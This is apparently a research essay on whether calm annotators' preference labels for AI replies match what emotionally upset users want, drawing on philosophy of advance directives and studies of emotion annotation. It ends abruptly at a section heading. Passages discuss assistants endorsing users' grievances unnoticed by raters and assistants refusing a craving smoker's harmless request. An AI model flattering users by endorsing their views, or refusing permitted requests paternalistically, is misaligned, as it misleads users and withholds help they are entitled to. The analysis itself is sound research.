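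### Dworkin and Dresser on earlier wishes

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person's earlier wishes should override present ones, mostly in cases of dementia. The standard example is a patient who left written instructions (an advance directive) refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. She now has dementia, has forgotten her reasons, and enjoys her days.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) prefers to explain our respect for people's choices by saying that autonomy lets people shape a life according to their own values. He finds it inadequate to say that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them, as many smokers do. On the autonomy view, the directive is binding because the patient made it while she could still see her choices as part of a whole life.

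Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. If he begs while deranged by an accident, Dworkin thinks they should refuse, provided he would recover his competence and be appalled. His regret is predictable in both cases, so the difference between them is whether he was competent to change his mind when he begged.

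People who are furious, craving or exhausted are almost always competent in Dworkin's sense, which is a general capacity to run one's life rather than clear thinking at a given moment. His argument, though famous as a defence of earlier wishes, therefore supports the in-the-moment standard for nearly every upset user. That support is limited because Dworkin is discussing what others may impose on a person or deny them, and an assistant that declines to write an insult leaves the user free to write it.

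Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, rejects Dworkin's conclusion about dementia and argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) gives as one reason that healthy people often overestimate how badly illness and disability would affect their well-being, so a directive written while calm and competent may rest on a false prediction.

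According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dresser also argues that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it is too late to serve interests the patient no longer has. Dworkin replies that some interests can be satisfied without anyone feeling it. A sailor who cared about preserving a wooden boat has an interest in its survival even after death. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues instead that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires they have now. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* repeats Nancy Rhoden's objection that attending only to the present patient treats her as if she had never been competent.

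Unlike a dementia patient, whose competent self will not return, an angry user will be calm again by morning and will have to deal with whatever they did overnight. Dresser's point about time, which favours the present patient in dementia, therefore gives us a reason to give weight to the calm user as well as the furious one.

Outsiders may also choose a different standard for others than for themselves. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans to imagine someone with dementia whose present wish about treatment contradicted an earlier one.

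| Share who would follow the present wish | Deciding for a stranger | Deciding for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Refused treatment earlier, wants it now | 78% | 59% |
| Wanted treatment earlier, refuses it now | 64% | 54% |

If annotators resemble these participants, some will favor what users ask for now, while the users might want their calm judgment to count for more. This tendency would counteract an empathy gap. But the participants were told the present wish, whereas annotators often have to guess it.

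### The case for the user's interests

Sometimes a user wants something harmful both tonight and tomorrow, so neither of the user's own standards would count against it. An annotator who judges by the user's interests can still object. Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode that developers optimize and evaluate for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. They distinguish supporting a person from endorsing what the person believes or plans. If a user fears that the neighbours are spying on them, an annotator comparing two replies can apply this distinction by preferring the one that takes the fear seriously without confirming the belief.

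The usual objection is paternalism, since somebody has to decide what is good for the user. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the assistant's role (concierge, collaborator or coach), get a short reason whenever it pushed back, and could overrule it. They admit this does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer people.

Their answer is harder to apply to annotation. The user doesn't choose the annotator, never learns the annotator's reasons and can't overrule the label. If the instructions don't define well-being, annotators will use their own definitions, and a calm annotator's idea of what is good for people may reflect little more than what that annotator prefers when calm. Annotators can reduce this problem by considering what the particular user cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on any reasonable theory, attaining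 what one values is a large part of what is good for a person. But the more closely an annotator follows the user's own values, the closer the well-being standard comes to the user's calm standard.

### Four hard cases

The users below are invented, and the entries are guesses about what each standard would favour.

| User | In-the-moment standard | Calm standard | Interests, as an outsider might judge them |
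|---|---|---|---|
| Grieving, wants comfort only | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort, unless there are signs of danger |
| Has quit smoking, asks which shop is still open | The name of the shop | Probably help with not going | Help with not going |
| Angry, wants a cruel message sharpened | A crueller message | Often a delay, or a firm message without the cruelty | The same, and the recipient matters too |
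| Exhausted, wants the short answer | The short answer | The short answer, with anything urgent first | The same, if a long answer would go unread |

The grieving user's father died on Tuesday, and the user writes that they don't want advice. An annotator compares a few warm sentences with a reply that adds a list of bereavement services and things to do before the funeral, and rates the reply with the list as more helpful. That rating goes against what the user wants now, and it is probably also a mistake by the calm standard, since few people look back on that week and wish they had been given more lists. The argument against calm annotators therefore holds here under either standard. The case would be different if the user mentioned not having eaten for days or not wanting to go on living.

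The smoker's earlier decision to quit conflicts with what they want while craving a cigarette. The decision resembles an advance directive, and the user is now asking for help in breaking it. On Dworkin's view, a competent person may do so. The user could find an open shop on a map in seconds, so withholding the name protects them very little and may insult them. A reply that names the shop and suggests waiting ten minutes first might satisfy both standards reasonably well. If the annotator has to choose between a bare address and a refusal with encouragement, the better choice depends on what the user has said. A user who mentions having quit when the question did not require it may want to be talked out of smoking. A user who asked the assistant yesterday not to help them buy cigarettes has made a Ulysses contract, which is a stronger reason to refuse.

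The angry user wants to send an ex-partner something that will really hurt. The ex-partner will read the response too, so it should not be judged only by what the user wants. The unequal consequences that Van Boven and colleagues describe also matter, since the user can wait and send the message tomorrow but cannot take it back once it is sent. Both considerations favour the less cruel reply, whatever the user wants tonight. A calm annotator can still get this wrong by assuming that every angry person will want to be friends again. If the ex-partner was abusive, the user may be proud of a harsh message for years, and a reply that suggests apologizing would fail by every standard in the table.

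An exhausted user who has just come off a night shift asks whether a parking fine has to be paid today. One reply gives only the deadline, which is Friday. The other gives the same date in its fourth paragraph, after explaining how to appeal. The short reply is better even by the calm standard, unless the right to appeal runs out that night, because that standard concerns what would have served the user when they asked. A rested annotator may prefer the long reply, believing that the user will appreciate it after some sleep. Perhaps the user would if they read it then, but they asked before going to bed.

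### Predicting the hot state for the sake of the calm one

The parking fine example shows why an annotator who aims at the calm standard can't ignore the hot state. The user reads the reply while upset, and it can help them once they're calm only through what they do with it in that state. If they stop reading after the first line, good advice in the third paragraph won't help them then or later.

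A simple formula shows the effect. Let p be the probability that the user reads a reply and takes it in while in the hot state, and let v be the reply's value to the calm user if they do. If we ignore any harm from annoying the user, the reply's expected value to the calm user is p × v. The numbers here are again made up.

| Reply | Value if taken in (v) | True p | True expected value | Calm annotator's p | Annotator's expected value |
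|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Acknowledgement and one step | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

This annotator knows exactly what the calm user values but still picks the wrong reply by the calm standard, because they assume a furious person will read a plan about as patiently as they themselves would. We said earlier that an annotator with a = 1 is exactly right by the calm standard. That result holds only if the user is about equally likely to take in either reply.

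How much strong emotion lowers p is uncertain. The closest evidence is the research on attention that Van Boven and colleagues review, which includes a finding that emotional arousal impairs attention to earlier or later emotional events. None of it measured whether upset people can follow written advice. Some may well be desperate enough for help to read a long reply several times, and for them the full plan would be better. An annotator who judges by the user's interests faces the same uncertainty, because advice can't improve the user's health if the user doesn't take it in.

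## How far annotators' ratings depart from users' own

An annotator who reads the midnight message about the sister has to judge both what the user feels and which reply the user would want. One annotator could see that the user is furious and still mark the calm plan as better. Another could mistake the fury for sadness, decide that sad people want comfort before advice, and mark reply A, the one the user wants. The preference label records only the second judgment, so evidence that outsiders misread feelings bears on labels only indirectly, and each judgment needs its own evidence.

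### Recognising what the user feels

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well strangers read emotion in writing, using 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. The writers picked every emotion they thought a post expressed from a list of 27, or marked it as neutral. Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

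Li and colleagues scored the annotators' labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of the annotators' labels that the writers had also chosen) and recall (the share of the writers' labels that the annotators had also chosen).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten writers marked their posts as angry, and annotators marked eight posts as angry, four of them correctly. Precision is 4/8, recall is 4/10 and F1 is about 0.44 out of a maximum of 1. The figures below are macro averages, calculated by scoring each emotion separately and averaging the scores, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

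| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators unlike the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Similar annotators did slightly better than dissimilar ones, and the difference was statistically reliable. People and models had almost the same precision, so the models' advantage came from finding more of the writers' emotions. Majority voting may exaggerate that advantage, because an emotion that only one annotator in three noticed did not count, and the people agreed with one another less than the models did. For sadness and grief, similar annotators did at least as well as the models.

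These scores are low partly because the task is demanding. A reader who marks annoyance where the writer marked anger gets no credit, even though the misjudgment is small. Macro averaging also weights the emotion of relief, which hardly anyone identified, as heavily as anger. The writers were labelling posts up to a year old, and someone who had posted in a rage was probably calm by then, so the writers' own labels may reflect a retrospective empathy gap.

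A customer service study comes closer to the situation of someone writing to an assistant. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 participants each hold 12 written conversations with what they believed was an automated agent. Human operators actually wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending, sometimes by misunderstanding the customer or refusing to help. The participants' problems came from scenarios, but the operators really did obstruct them. Afterwards, participants labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages.

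Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The outsiders agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.61, but agreement between an outsider and the participant averaged only 0.21. Outsiders can therefore agree on a reading of a message that its writer does not share, and a developer who checks only whether annotators agree would miss this difference.

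The outsiders seem to have relied on explicit wording. They often marked gratitude where participants had not, perhaps because people say "thank you" out of habit. When participants reported fear or relief, the outsiders usually did not mark it. Anger was one of the easier emotions to recognise, but both sides marked it in only 23% of the messages that either side marked as angry. The figure for annoyance was 15%, and the messages participants marked as annoyed overlapped almost as much with those the outsiders marked as neutral (12%).

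Outsiders may also misjudge how strongly someone feels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) compared speakers' ratings of themselves with outsiders' ratings in two sets of recordings. They treated valence (how negative or positive a feeling is) separately from activation (how calm or worked up the person is). They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

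| Recordings | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Unscripted monologues, which speakers rated straight afterwards | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| Acted conversations, which speakers rated after watching themselves | 0.56 | 0.78 |

In the unscripted monologues, outsiders could tell to some extent whether a speaker felt good or bad, but their ratings had no relation to how worked up the speaker felt (activation). Part of the reason may be that outsiders rated segments of about 12 seconds, while speakers rated a whole monologue of about two minutes. But averaging the segment ratings did not improve agreement on activation, which fell to −0.18.

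El-Tawil and colleagues think timing explains the higher agreement in the acted conversations. A speaker who watches a recording sees what an outsider sees. This fits the idea that people looking back on a hot state judge it much as a stranger would. But actors also try to make their emotions visible, which could also explain the higher agreement, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

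El-Tawil and colleagues also trained models on outsiders' labels from a large collection of podcasts. The audio model had learned how people sound to others, so it predicted other outsiders' activation ratings of the monologues reasonably well (0.48) but could hardly predict the speakers' own (0.03). A reward model trained on annotators' labels could likewise become good at predicting annotators' ratings without becoming good at predicting users' ratings.

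Chat annotators have no audio. Models that read only transcripts reached just 0.11 for the outsiders' activation ratings, which suggests that the words conveyed little about activation. A furious user who types in capitals and swears reveals more than a transcript does. Valence was much easier to predict when the speaker was talking about something personally important, and one language model's predictions reached 0.8 on the monologues it rated as most significant to the speaker. Annotators reading about a quarrel with a sister can probably tell that the user feels bad. They may have more trouble telling an irritated user from an enraged one, which matters because the change in what a user wants should grow with the strength of the emotion.

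### Having a conversation and reading one

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) is an early direct comparison of users' and outsiders' ratings of chatbots. It used 1,920 existing conversations with four chatbots of the early 2020s. Researchers had given each user an emotion and a situation to role-play, half of them positive and half negative. After chatting, the users rated how polite, empathetic, likable, repetitive and sensible the chatbot was, and gave the conversation an overall score. Svikhnushina and Pu collected three new ratings of each conversation from outsiders, using the same questions, and one set from GPT-4.

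| Correlation with the ratings of people who had the conversation | Outsiders | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Averages for each chatbot | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.32 means the outsiders' scores account for about 10% of the variation in the participants' scores, compared with about 35% for GPT-4's scores. Much of the outsiders' shortfall could be noise, since they barely agreed with one another (alpha between 0.05 and 0.11). Even with an alpha of 0.11, the average of three outsiders' scores could not be expected to correlate with any standard at much above 0.5.

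Averaging over many conversations removes most of this noise, which is why the second row looks much better. That row also overstates how well the outsiders did, because with only four chatbots, one that is clearly different from the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared rankings instead of scores, the outsiders' correlation fell to 0.61, which was not statistically reliable. Outsiders could probably still tell a developer that one chatbot was much better or worse than the others. However, preference labels concern single replies, where the outsiders' scores were far less informative.

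The participants also rated the chatbots differently in positive and negative situations, and the size of that difference depended on the chatbot. Neither effect appeared in the outsiders' ratings. This would be expected if readers allow too little for the user's emotional situation, although noisy ratings can also hide a real effect. The participants were role-playing, so a person assigned anger was imagining it, much as an annotator would have to. The comparison therefore shows how much ratings change between having a conversation and reading it, but not how much further they would change if the person had really been angry.

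Outsiders seem to agree least about the social side of a conversation. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) estimated the reliability of a single outsider's rating, on a scale where 1 means no noise, at 0.30 for the accuracy of a system's recommendations, but only 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for how human the system seemed. Training can raise agreement. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues found that communication experts agreed with one another moderately well, and that crowdworkers often differed from the experts. Among other things, raters judged how far a reply would make the person who shared a problem feel understood or cared for. But the study compared outsiders only with other outsiders, and the customer-service results show that outsiders can agree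 and still differ from the person concerned.

### Predicting the user's choice between replies

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, asked outsiders to do almost exactly what an annotator must do to represent a user. The users were 11 American adults, who spoke for themselves in 200 conversations with language models on randomly assigned topics such as money, politics or friends. After each conversation, they reviewed every turn. They saw the model's original reply and a second one it had written after learning what they would have preferred, wrote an ideal reply of their own, and compared the three in pairs. They did this in the same session as the conversation, so their answers are closer to in-the-moment judgments than ratings made days later would be.

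In a pilot, three annotators read seven of these conversations and predicted the participants' answers. Random guessing would match, on average, half of the participants' choices between replies.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between replies that matched the user's | 50% | 72% | 63% |
| Correct yes/no answers about what the user wanted a reply to do | 81% | 80% | 74% |
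| Overlap with the user's goals for the conversation (1 = identical) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| F1 for the user's emotions | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The annotators were about equally good at recognising emotions, but one did no better than chance at choosing replies and another did fairly well. All three did badly at identifying the user's goals, such as venting, getting advice or feeling less alone. In the quarrel, the choice between A and B depends largely on whether the user wants to vent or get advice. The annotators' answers may have overlapped little with the users' simply because users could tick several goals and the annotators ticked too few.

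Seven conversations are too few to say how good annotators are in general. The choices were also unusual. One of the three replies was the user's own work, so an annotator could do well by spotting the reply that sounded like the user, which isn't possible when a model writes every reply. Strong emotion may also have been rare in the 200 participants' conversations, since Lubrano and colleagues assigned topics and didn't try to upset anyone.

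To judge whether 72% or even 50% is bad, we need to know how consistent users' own ratings are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies that made different use of stored information about them, and some repeated the task in a second session. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

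A short calculation turns this into a benchmark. Suppose that a person picks one particular reply with probability q each time, independently of what they picked before. They make the same choice twice with probability:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, so q = 0.8

Someone who knew this person's leanings perfectly and always named the likelier reply would match a given choice 80% of the time. An annotator with the same leanings and the same inconsistency would match it 68% of the time. The three annotators in the *AttuneBench* pilot averaged 62%. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ, but it suggests that much of the gap between 62% and 100% comes from users' own inconsistency, which no annotator could remove.

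In the pilot, one annotator had also been the user in one of the seven conversations. When asked weeks later to predict the answers they had given as the user, they matched 60%, slightly below their average for the other six conversations. This is only one case, but it suggests that users also partly guess when they look back on their own conversations.

Lubrano and colleagues also tested 11 language models on all 200 conversations. In these larger samples, models good at naming the user's emotions were not reliably good at predicting which reply the user preferred. In the 40 conversations after which the user's mood had worsened, the models were worst at tracking emotions and best at predicting choices, though they predicted only 56% of those choices correctly. The dancing experiment also suggested that the two skills are separate. An annotator's skill at reading emotions is therefore poor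 evidence that they can choose the reply a user would prefer.

Some of what decides a user's rating may not be in the conversation. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers had 695 conversations with language models and rated the empathy of each reply as they went. A single poor reply considerably lowered the rating of the whole conversation. The workers often explained their ratings by referring to expectations they had never stated to the model. When a language model was used to estimate their ratings on a five-level scale, it got 49% exactly right, and its correlation with them was 0.37. The study did not test human outsiders, but they would also lack access to those unstated expectations.

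### Chatbot empathy according to observers and users

Reviews of empathy research offer much larger samples, but they may not answer the same question. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) combined 13 studies in which raters compared written answers to patients' questions from clinicians and from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. The chatbots' answers scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy, which Howcroft and colleagues equate to about two points on a ten-point scale. A rater comparing one answer of each kind would find the chatbot's more empathic about 73% of the time.

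The raters were clinicians, students, lay people and "patient proxies" who stood in for the patients, and none of them had asked the questions. Ratings varied with the type of rater, but not in a consistent direction. In one study, lupus patients saw a much larger advantage for the chatbot's English answers than rheumatologists did (1.32 points against 0.13), but rheumatologists saw the larger advantage for its Chinese answers (0.48 against 0.18).

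In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking among people who had taken part in the conversations. These participants rated chatbots as less empathic than human partners, both on a single question about "genuine empathy" and on more detailed scales. The researchers analysed 155 text conversations about news articles, 96 with a chatbot and 59 between two people.

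The two sets of results differ in too many ways besides who gave the ratings to show that observers overrate chatbots' empathy and users don't.

| | Howcroft and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Outsiders reading answers | People who had the conversation |
| Human comparison | Clinicians answering health questions | Crowdworkers discussing the news |
| Did raters know which was the chatbot? | Almost never | A "Bot:" label gave it away |
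| Usual question | How empathic is this answer? | Did your partner have genuine empathy? |

A busy doctor answering a stranger's email is easier to outdo on warmth than someone whose only task is to chat. Liu's chatbots also had instructions to write at most two sentences at a time, and Howcroft and colleagues note that shorter chatbot answers tend to seem less empathic. The questions also differ in meaning, since a person can find a message very empathic and still deny that a machine has genuine empathy.

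The evidence on the label is mixed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies in which people perceived less empathy in a message when they believed an AI had written it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), readers scored a language model's texts half a standard deviation higher than people's texts for understanding another's perspective, regardless of the label. The label is unlikely to explain all of Liu's result, because GPT-4o also gave chatbots lower scores on average when it rated the same conversations without being told who was the chatbot.

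Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's scores with the users' own, conversation by conversation. For the chatbots, the correlation was only 0.06. An outside rater can thus reach the same overall verdict as users and still be almost useless for predicting what a particular user thought. Svikhnushina and Pu's outside raters showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

Empathy ratings are an imperfect guide to which reply a user wants. Liu's participants rated their conversations with chatbots as better overall, even though they found the chatbots less empathic. A humanlike manner made the angry phone customers described earlier less satisfied with the service. Annotators who choose the warmer reply because they assume upset users want warmth may correctly identify the more empathic reply but not the one the user wants.

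Users and outsiders can disagree about how warm the same system is. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a trial of three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, one deliberately designed to lack empathy. A language model rated that version clearly lowest, and the researchers thought the difference was obvious, but some users rated it the most empathic of the three. Those users may have been responding to something other than the wording, such as whether the coaching helped them. The outsiders judged the chatbot's design correctly, but their ratings would have been wrong as predictions of what those users would say.

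### Replies that take the user's side

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) separately measures three ways a reply can respond to an upset user. Soothe means comforting the user, which includes treating their feelings as understandable and calming them down. Reframe means offering another interpretation of the situation, explaining the user's reaction or gently questioning their moral judgment. Endorse means siding with the user by agreeing with their account of what caused the trouble or who is to blame, or intensifying their emotion.

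In the quarrel, a soothing reply might tell the user that what the sister said would hurt anyone. A reframing reply might suggest that the sister was exhausted, and an endorsing reply might agree that she is selfish and wanted to cause pain. Reply A acknowledges the anger, and a small change of wording would turn it into endorsement. In Chi's data, endorsement had almost no correlation with soothing, so a reply can sound very kind whether or not it endorses the user's view.

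Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts from venting and advice forums three times, once with no special instructions, once with instructions to write as a close friend, and once with instructions to write as a therapist. Two other language models recorded whether each behaviour was present in the replies and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The table shows how the instructions changed the scores, in standard deviations from the uninstructed replies.

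| Instructions | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both roles made GPT-5.6 more soothing, but it took the user's side more often as a friend and less often as a therapist. Replies also contained more endorsement when people were venting than when they wanted advice.

Chi and colleagues then tested whether lay raters notice these differences. They showed each of 94 American adults one post and its three replies, without revealing that a model had written the replies or the instructions behind them. The adults looked for the same behaviours and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was. Two raters with clinical training had independently scored 60 of the 90 replies. The next table counts a behaviour as present or absent only where both trained raters agreed, and shows the majority view of the lay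 raters.

| Behaviour | Present, and lay raters noticed it | Absent, and lay raters saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% |

The lay raters identified 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had found. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%, so lay raters may be no worse at spotting endorsement than at spotting reframing. Endorsement was hard for the trained raters too. Their agreement on it was 0.40, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Agreement between individual lay raters on endorsement was only 0.08.

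The lay raters' overall opinions differed little between the three kinds of reply. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the uninstructed ones 2.73. They could still tell the replies apart to some extent, correctly guessing the instructions behind a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Preference labels from raters like these would give a developer little reason to favour either style, and an assistant could become more or less inclined to take users' side without the labels showing it.

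Chi and colleagues present this as a blind spot in evaluation by user preference, but the lay raters had not written the posts, and most were presumably calm. The results therefore show what outsiders overlook in a reply, but not what the people who posted on Reddit would have wanted. Someone in a rage might notice at once that a reply agrees with them and like it much better for that reason. The almost equal scores for friend and therapist would then hide a strong in-the-moment preference for the friend. The person venting might also have been as indifferent as the lay raters were.

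The trained raters' judgments don't settle this either, because the raters were asked to detect endorsement, not to judge whether the user was better off without it. Chi and colleagues accept that agreement can be appropriate, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. If the sister did behave cruelly, a reply that doesn't say so could fail the user both that night and the next day.

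## Whether the disagreement is an empathy gap

Annotators can disagree with users for many reasons unrelated to being calm. If an empathy gap is the cause, annotators' errors should lean towards what they themselves would want when calm, and should grow with the strength of the user's emotion. Other explanations predict different patterns. The comparisons of users and outsiders described so far can test these explanations only in part, because they did not record both a user's real emotional state and the outsider's own calm preference between the same replies.

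### Missing context

The user in the quarrel with her sister knows years of history that she never typed. If missing context explains the disagreement, giving annotators more background should bring their judgments closer to users' judgments, whatever mood the users are in.

Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) tested a modest version of this in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*. They recorded 28 people at the University of Michigan talking about subjects such as an embarrassing moment, once during final exams and again afterwards. They cut the recordings into 2,574 clips, and crowdworkers rated each clip for activation and valence. Some crowdworkers heard clips in random order, and others heard a monologue's clips in their original order. The table shows the average distance between the crowdworkers' ratings and the speakers' own.

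| | Random order | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, during exams | 2.03 | 1.96 |
| Activation, after exams | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| Valence, during exams | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Valence, after exams | 1.20 | 1.12 |

Hearing the clips in sequence removed only 3–8% of the distance. However, the extra context was just the earlier part of the same monologue, and knowing a speaker's wider circumstances might have helped more. Outsiders were further off about activation during exams, as an empathy gap about feelings would predict. But the distances don't show whether outsiders guessed too high or too low, so they might have overestimated how worked up the stressed speakers were.

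GPT-4 rated the same chatbot conversations as Svikhnushina and Pu's outsiders and came much closer to the participants' own ratings. The text therefore contained clues that the outsiders did not use, and missing context cannot explain the errors that GPT-4 avoided. Context does matter in some cases. Li and colleagues found that many of the social media posts that outsiders misread most badly came from Reddit discussions, and the outsiders had not seen the rest of the thread.

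### Random noise

Careless or inconsistent annotators would make errors in both directions and disagree with one another as well as with users. Svikhnushina and Pu's outsiders fit this description, with agreement of only 0.05 to 0.11. This was after the researchers had rejected 244 of 964 batches, partly for suspicious timing or contradictory answers. Inattention is common in such work. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, cite a study of four crowdsourcing platforms in which about half the participants failed at least one attention check.

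A standard correction gives a rough idea of how much noise matters. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of three is:

3r / (1 + 2r)

With r = 0.11, the reliability of the outsiders' ratings is about 0.27. Dividing their correlation with participants, 0.32, by the square root of 0.27 gives about 0.62, the estimated correlation if the outsiders' ratings had no noise. Noise in the outsiders' ratings thus accounts for much of the disagreement, and the participants' own inconsistency accounts for some of the rest.

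The customer-service conversations are harder to explain this way, because the outsiders agreed on a reading that the customers did not share. A shared error could come from an empathy gap or from taking polite phrases at face value.

### Reading a conversation and taking part in it

Participants in a conversation can judge it differently from observers, even when nobody is upset. In *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) studied small talk about topics like travel and films. Participants chatted for 15 to 20 minutes with an on-screen character while a hidden operator chose its lines. Immediately afterwards, 60 of them watched a video of their own conversation and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange. Five outsiders rated the same videos.

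The correlation between a participant's ratings and the outsiders' averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.79. An equally low correlation between annotators and angry users would therefore be evidence of an empathy gap only if the correlation with calm users were higher.

Komatani and colleagues also asked participants and outsiders 18 questions about rapport. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers but 48% in the participants'. The researchers conclude that outsiders rely on a simple impression of whether a conversation went well or badly. Some of this difference may come from comparing the average of five outsiders' answers with one participant's answers. Averaging removes noise that would otherwise look like extra dimensions.

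Comparing emotional conversations with ordinary ones would help separate the effect of taking part from an empathy gap. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* includes 157 conversations in which people told a chatbot about an emotional experience of their own and 157 in which they asked it about a topic such as the piano. Outsiders should misjudge both kinds about equally if the disagreement comes from not having taken part, but should do worse on the emotional ones if there is an empathy gap.

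| Average preference rating, from 1 to 5 | Emotional | Informational |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3.47 | 3.96 |
| Outsiders | 3.50 | 3.56 |

At face value, the outsiders were right about the emotional conversations and wrong about the informational ones, the opposite of what an empathy gap predicts. But the outsiders rated only 96 of the conversations, which the researchers had selected to cover the full range of users' scores for how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. Users tended to prefer conversations in which the style seemed similar, so the selected conversations, particularly the informational ones, were probably less popular with users than the full set. The dataset is public, so anyone could repeat the comparison using only the conversations that both groups rated. Even that would be an imperfect test of an empathy gap, because the users were remembering an emotion, and some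 had chosen a pleasant one such as excitement.

### Demographic distance and role-played emotion

If demographic distance causes the errors, annotators should do better with users of their own age, gender and race, whether or not those users are upset. Li and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, but most of the error remained when all three traits matched. Telling language models the writer's age, gender and race also made little practical difference. Other differences, such as never having had a sister, might matter more.

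Li and colleagues also noticed something that an empathy gap would not predict. Many of the posts that outsiders misread most badly seemed emotional, but the writers had marked them as neutral, so outsiders had seen more emotion than the writers reported. The writers may have underestimated their own earlier feelings, but this is still a reason to doubt that outsiders always see too little emotion.

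Role-play is more likely to hide an empathy gap than to create one. Svikhnushina and Pu's participants were imagining their emotions, just as the outsiders were. If everyone was calm, an empathy gap would have affected both groups in the same way, so it would not have made them disagree. Their disagreement must come mostly from something else, unless acting out anger made some participants angry.

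### Different instructions and guidelines

Annotators sometimes answer a different question from the one users answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label the same items differently when asked a factual question than when asked a normative one. MIT's summary of the research, *Study*, reports that models trained on factual labels often judge rule violations more harshly than people do.

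In the quarrel, an annotator could say that A does more to acknowledge the anger, that B is the reply the user ought to get, and that A is the one she would choose. These answers are consistent because the first is a description, the second a recommendation and the third a prediction. Only the prediction can contain an empathy gap. If the instructions explain the disagreement, rewording them should change the ratings as much for calm users as for furious ones.

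Many annotators follow guidelines that don't mention what the user wants. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) asked annotators whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings, or tried to explore them. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) scored empathy automatically and notes that the score measures the empathy a reply expresses, not what the person seeking support perceives. An annotator who follows such a guideline perfectly could still choose a reply that the user dislikes.

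A guideline is likely to push ratings in a consistent direction. If it rewards practical advice, annotators will agree in preferring B, whether the user is calm or furious. When the user is furious, their ratings would look like those of annotators with an empathy gap. Training can have a similar effect. Chi and colleagues' trained and lay raters often disagreed about the same replies, although there is no reason to think one group was more upset than the other.

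Some researchers ask annotators to judge on someone else's behalf. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a person and decided which of two answers to a coding question would serve that person better. But the person was fictional, so nobody could check whether the annotators were right.

### Tired and moody annotators

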